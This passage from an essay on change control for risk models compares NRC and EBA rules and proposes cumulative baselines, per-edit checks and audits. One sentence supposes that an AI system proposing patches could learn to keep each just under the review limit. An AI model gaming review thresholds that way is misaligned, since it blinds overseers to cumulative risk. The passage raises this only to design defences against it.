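An industry standard that the NRC endorses divides changes to the model into maintenance and upgrades. Maintenance keeps the model consistent with the plant using methods that reviewers have already examined, for instance by adding five years of pump failures to the data. An upgrade introduces a method new to the model, uses an existing method in a new context, or extends what the model covers, for instance by adding earthquakes. Upgrades need a peer review of the affected parts by people who didn't work on them.

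The distinction depends on the method, not the size of the effect, so maintenance could double the estimated risk without a peer review. That is reasonable if reviewers trust the method and someone checks the new data, but the people who run the plant still need to know about the new estimate. An institution with a world model therefore needs one rule for when experts must examine the model and another for when its users must reconsider what they are doing.

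### Small changes that add up

A limit on each change can fail when there are many changes. Suppose reviewers must examine any revision that changes the operator's probability of catastrophe by more than 25%, and modellers raise it by 20% four times:

| Revision | Probability of catastrophe | Change from the previous version | Change from the original version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.0006 | 20% | 20% |
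| Second | 0.00072 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 0.000864 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 0.00104 | 20% | 107% |

Every revision passes, yet the last one crosses the operator's threshold of 0.001. Four updates made in good faith could easily have this result.

The remedy is to compare each revision with a cumulative baseline, the last version that had a full review. The second revision would then exceed the limit, with a change of 44%. If reviewers approved it, 0.00072 would become the new baseline, and the fourth revision, which crosses the threshold, would exceed the limit too. Only a full review should reset the baseline, because if quick checks could reset it, small changes could again add up without a full review.

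A cumulative baseline doesn't replace a direct check of known thresholds. A single revision from 0.00085 to 0.00104 is a change of only 22%, but it reverses the operator's choice. The baseline also doesn't catch drift from new data when nobody has edited the model, so someone should watch the forecasts too.

Banks may not split one material change into several smaller ones. Under the EBA's draft, changes that a bank makes at the same time, or that are of the same nature, count as one. A bank that phases in a change over more than a year may test the parts separately if it gives the supervisor its plan. For trading models, the supervisor must combine related changes that a bank submits separately.

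None of these rules requires adding up unrelated changes made at different times. Five separate revisions that each lower a credit model's risk-weighted total by 4% lower it by 18% altogether. A single revision of that size would need approval, but each of the five falls below even the 5% threshold for advance notice. The NRC's guide comes closer to addressing this, because it calls for considering the combined effect of earlier changes to the plant in the decision.

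The EBA's draft also leaves a gap when one change affects several models. Suppose a bank with a total of €100 billion has four models that each account for €20 billion, and a new method lowers each by €1.4 billion. The bank tests each model separately, so it finds four falls of 1.4% in the group's total, each just under the 1.5% limit. Each model's own amount falls by 7%, well below the 15% limit. Together the four falls lower the group's total by 5.6%, but the size limits require only advance notice. The EBA chose separate tests to make the rule simpler for banks.

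### Errors that cancel out

Combining changes creates the opposite problem, because a large increase and a large decrease can cancel. Suppose a revision raises the operator's hazard rate from 0.001 to 0.0025 and lowers the chance that the barrier fails from 0.5 to 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is still 0.0005, so the revision will pass any limit on the total change. If the barrier figure should have stayed at 0.5, the true probability is 0.00125 and the operator should take the precaution.

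Reviewers should test each edit alone as well as the whole revision, and look more closely if either exceeds the limit. For trading models, the limits on components already catch some changes that cancel out in the total. Suppose a total of 100 consists of 60 for bad trading days and 40 for defaults, and a change lowers the first to 48 and raises the second to 52. The total is still 100, but one component has fallen by 20% and the other has risen by 30%, so the bank needs approval. For credit models, the EBA would require a breakdown whenever a bank combines several changes. It also refused to let banks offset extending one model against shrinking another.

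Changes can also cancel over time. If a forecast rises 25% and then falls 20%, it returns to its starting point, so a cumulative baseline shows no change. Adding up the sizes of all the changes, regardless of direction, would show that the model has been unstable and may need a review.

### Incentives to report small effects

The people who propose a revision usually calculate its effect, and they may benefit if it looks small. Banks have some discretion in these calculations. They can estimate the effect from a sample of loans when an exact figure isn't feasible, choose which 15 days to use for a trading model, and define what counts as a significant change in how a model ranks borrowers.

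The main safeguard is that someone else checks the category as well as the model. Under the EBA's draft, an independent team inside the bank would have to check both. For trading models, that team would also have to confirm that the 15 days are representative. The supervisor can then overrule the bank's choice.

Outside banking, reviewers could also check whether suspiciously many reported effects fall just below the limit, and recalculate the effects of a random sample of changes that passed. If 5% of those reports are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong report. These checks would be especially useful where AI systems propose the patches, as in the original plan for Safeguarded AI, because a system rewarded for getting patches accepted could learn to keep each one just under the limit.

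Slow or burdensome reviews also give people a reason to put off improvements. Some respondents told the EBA that requiring advance notice of stricter internal tests would encourage banks to delay them. The EBA agreed to let banks report stricter tests afterwards, but still required advance notice for removing a test or lowering its pass mark.

### A short review record

Banks must send their supervisor a description of each change, the reason for it, its effect and the loans it covers. Applications for approval also need technical documents and an independent review. The EBA's draft would also require banks to report whether the change corrects a fault and, if so, who found it. The 2014 and 2025 rules require applications to include the version numbers of the old and new models, but the EBA's draft leaves these out. Dropping them is a mistake for anyone who wants a cumulative baseline, because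 reviewers need to identify and run the old version to compare a revision with it.

A reviewer of a world model could ask for much less paper. Here is a possible record for the last of the four 20% increases, assuming that nobody reviewed the earlier ones:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Versions compared | Version 14 with version 13, and with version 10, the last to have a full review, all run on the same data |
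| What changed, and why | A higher hazard rate, after another year of failure records |
| Kind of change | New data, same method |
| Effect on the catastrophe forecast | 0.000864 to 0.00104, up 20% since version 13 and 107% since version 10 |
| Effect of each edit alone | The same, since there is only one edit |
| Best action | Changes from no precaution to precaution |
| Cost of a wrong choice | 0.037 a day without the precaution if version 14 is right, 0.136 a day with it if version 13 is right |
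| Category, and who checked it | Full review, because the cumulative change exceeds 25%; an engineer who didn't work on the revision repeated the calculation |
| What to do until the review ends | Go without the precaution unless version 14 is at least 79% likely to be right |

The 79% is one cost divided by the sum of both, 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.037). This calculation assumes that one of the two versions is right, so the reviewer should also ask whether the new failure records are evidence against both.
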